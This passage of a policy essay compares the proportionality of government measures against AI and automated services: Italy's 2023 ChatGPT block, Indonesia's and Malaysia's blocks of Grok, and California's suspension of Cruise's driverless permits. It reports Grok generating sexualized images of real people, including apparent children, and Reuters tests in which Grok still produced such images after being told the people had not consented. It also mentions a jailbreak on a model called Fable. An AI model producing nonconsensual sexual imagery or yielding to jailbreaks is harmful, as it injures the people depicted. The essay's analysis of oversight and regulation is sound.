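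The recovery may have come partly from people getting around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied this using daily data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same trend before the block. Tor use and searches for tools to bypass the block both rose significantly in Italy. The burden was therefore heaviest at the start, and the protection probably weakened as users found ways around the block.

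Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the 50 percent figure look less certain. It covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures the quality of their code as well as the quantity. After losing ChatGPT, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The block may therefore have done little harm on average, and may even have helped some people, although it disrupted others.

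Neither paper measures what Italians gained in privacy, so neither shows whether the block was proportionate. Both also study ChatGPT as it was in early 2023. Programmers now hand whole projects to AI agents, so a block today would interrupt far more of their work.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

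This harm was already happening in public, so nobody had to predict it. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later.

Disabling Grok's function for editing images of real people would have been far less restrictive than blocking the whole service. It would have stopped most of the harm and still let people ask Grok about the news or their homework. But only xAI could disable that function. A government that doesn't control the servers can order the company to act or tell internet providers to block Grok entirely.

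Malaysia's regulator had tried the first route, sending notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It concluded from the replies that the companies were relying mainly on users to report abuse. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced how many people could make such images but did not make the function safer. Malaysia therefore had good grounds to say that the milder measure was not available when it imposed the block.

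The blocks were only partly suitable. People could get around them with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. X also remained accessible, so a Malaysian woman could still find a fake image of herself that someone in another country had made. The blocks probably did more to pressure the company than to stop the images directly. Pressure can be a legitimate purpose, but a block used this way takes the service away from users who have done nothing wrong in order to persuade the company.

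On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after 12 days. Indonesia lifted its own on 1 February, after 22 days, and warned that the block could return.

Most of that time was unnecessary if the new safeguard worked, but Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the change still obtained sexualized images of people, even after telling it that those people did not consent. The governments were right not to rely on an announcement, although neither published a test that the company had to pass.

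### Cruise's driverless cars

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended two of Cruise's permits on 24 October, one for offering driverless cars to the public and one for testing them without a safety driver. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. It left in place a third permit, which allowed Cruise to keep testing its cars with a safety driver.

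This was the narrowest of the four measures relative to the danger. The car had made a bad decision with nobody there to correct it, so the DMV required a person to be present. Engineers could keep collecting evidence on real streets, which matters for a fault that may appear only in traffic. Passengers lost a convenient service but could take a taxi.

The DMV had already tried a milder measure in August, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. A cap like this reduces the number of accidents but doesn't make each car any safer.

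Cruise could also have repaired the software while its cars kept running, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The DMV had reason not to wait for a repair, because a regulator cannot safely choose a measure that depends on a company's reports if it cannot trust them. The DMV said that Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the car dragged the woman, and that it received the full recording only on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video from the start.

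The suspension had no end date. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later and then paused its supervised driving too, which the DMV had not required. Cruise never got the California permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market. The whole business ended after a formally narrow order, though the accident and Cruise's handling of it probably did more damage than the order.

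### The cases side by side

| | Anthropic, 2026 | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Grok, 2026 | Cruise, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger and evidence | Possible cyberattacks or foreign military use; evidence mostly secret and disputed | Unlawful use of data, no age check; mostly easy to verify | Sexualized images of real people; already public | Cars with no driver to correct mistakes; one serious injury and a disputed video |
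| Gentler measure | Send security-related requests to an older model; treat Mythos separately | Correction order with deadlines | Disable editing of real people's images, which only xAI could do | Smaller fleet, already tried; software repair |
| What it covered | All foreign nationals on paper, all users in practice | Data of people in Italy; OpenAI blocked users there | The whole chatbot, within each country | Driverless operation, but not tests with a safety driver |
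| How long it lasted | 18 days | About four weeks | 12 days in Malaysia, 22 in Indonesia | Never lifted |
| What ended it | New classifier and broad commitments | Most of a public list of changes | New safeguards and assurances from X | Nothing; the company left the business |

None of these measures began with a fixed end date, but three ended within a month, largely because a company that was losing users had a strong incentive to negotiate.

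The DMV's order could be narrow because California had years earlier created separate permits for cars with and without a safety driver. Cruise therefore knew exactly which cars the order affected. The Commerce Department based its restriction on nationality, which Anthropic's systems could not detect. Legislators could prepare for the next emergency by requiring developers to keep separate controls for a model's most dangerous functions, and to show in advance that the controls work.

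The cases also suggest that authorities with less technical control tend to use blunter measures. Indonesia could not switch off a single function of Grok, so it blocked Grok entirely. A credible threat of a block may be enough to get the company to make the narrower change itself, but someone then has to check that the change works, as the tests of Grok's new safeguard showed.

Four well-known cases cannot show how often such measures succeed, and these are well known because they were dramatic. The public seldom hears about an engineer turning off one faulty function for an afternoon, so the record probably makes interventions look broader and more contentious than they usually are. It also leaves out dangers that officials noticed but decided not to act on.

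We can't know what would have happened in June 2026 if Fable had stayed online. No known attack used the jailbreak, but that could be because the order prevented one or because there was never much danger. Only the Italian block has a study with a proper comparison group, and that study measured the burden on programmers, not how much harm the block prevented.
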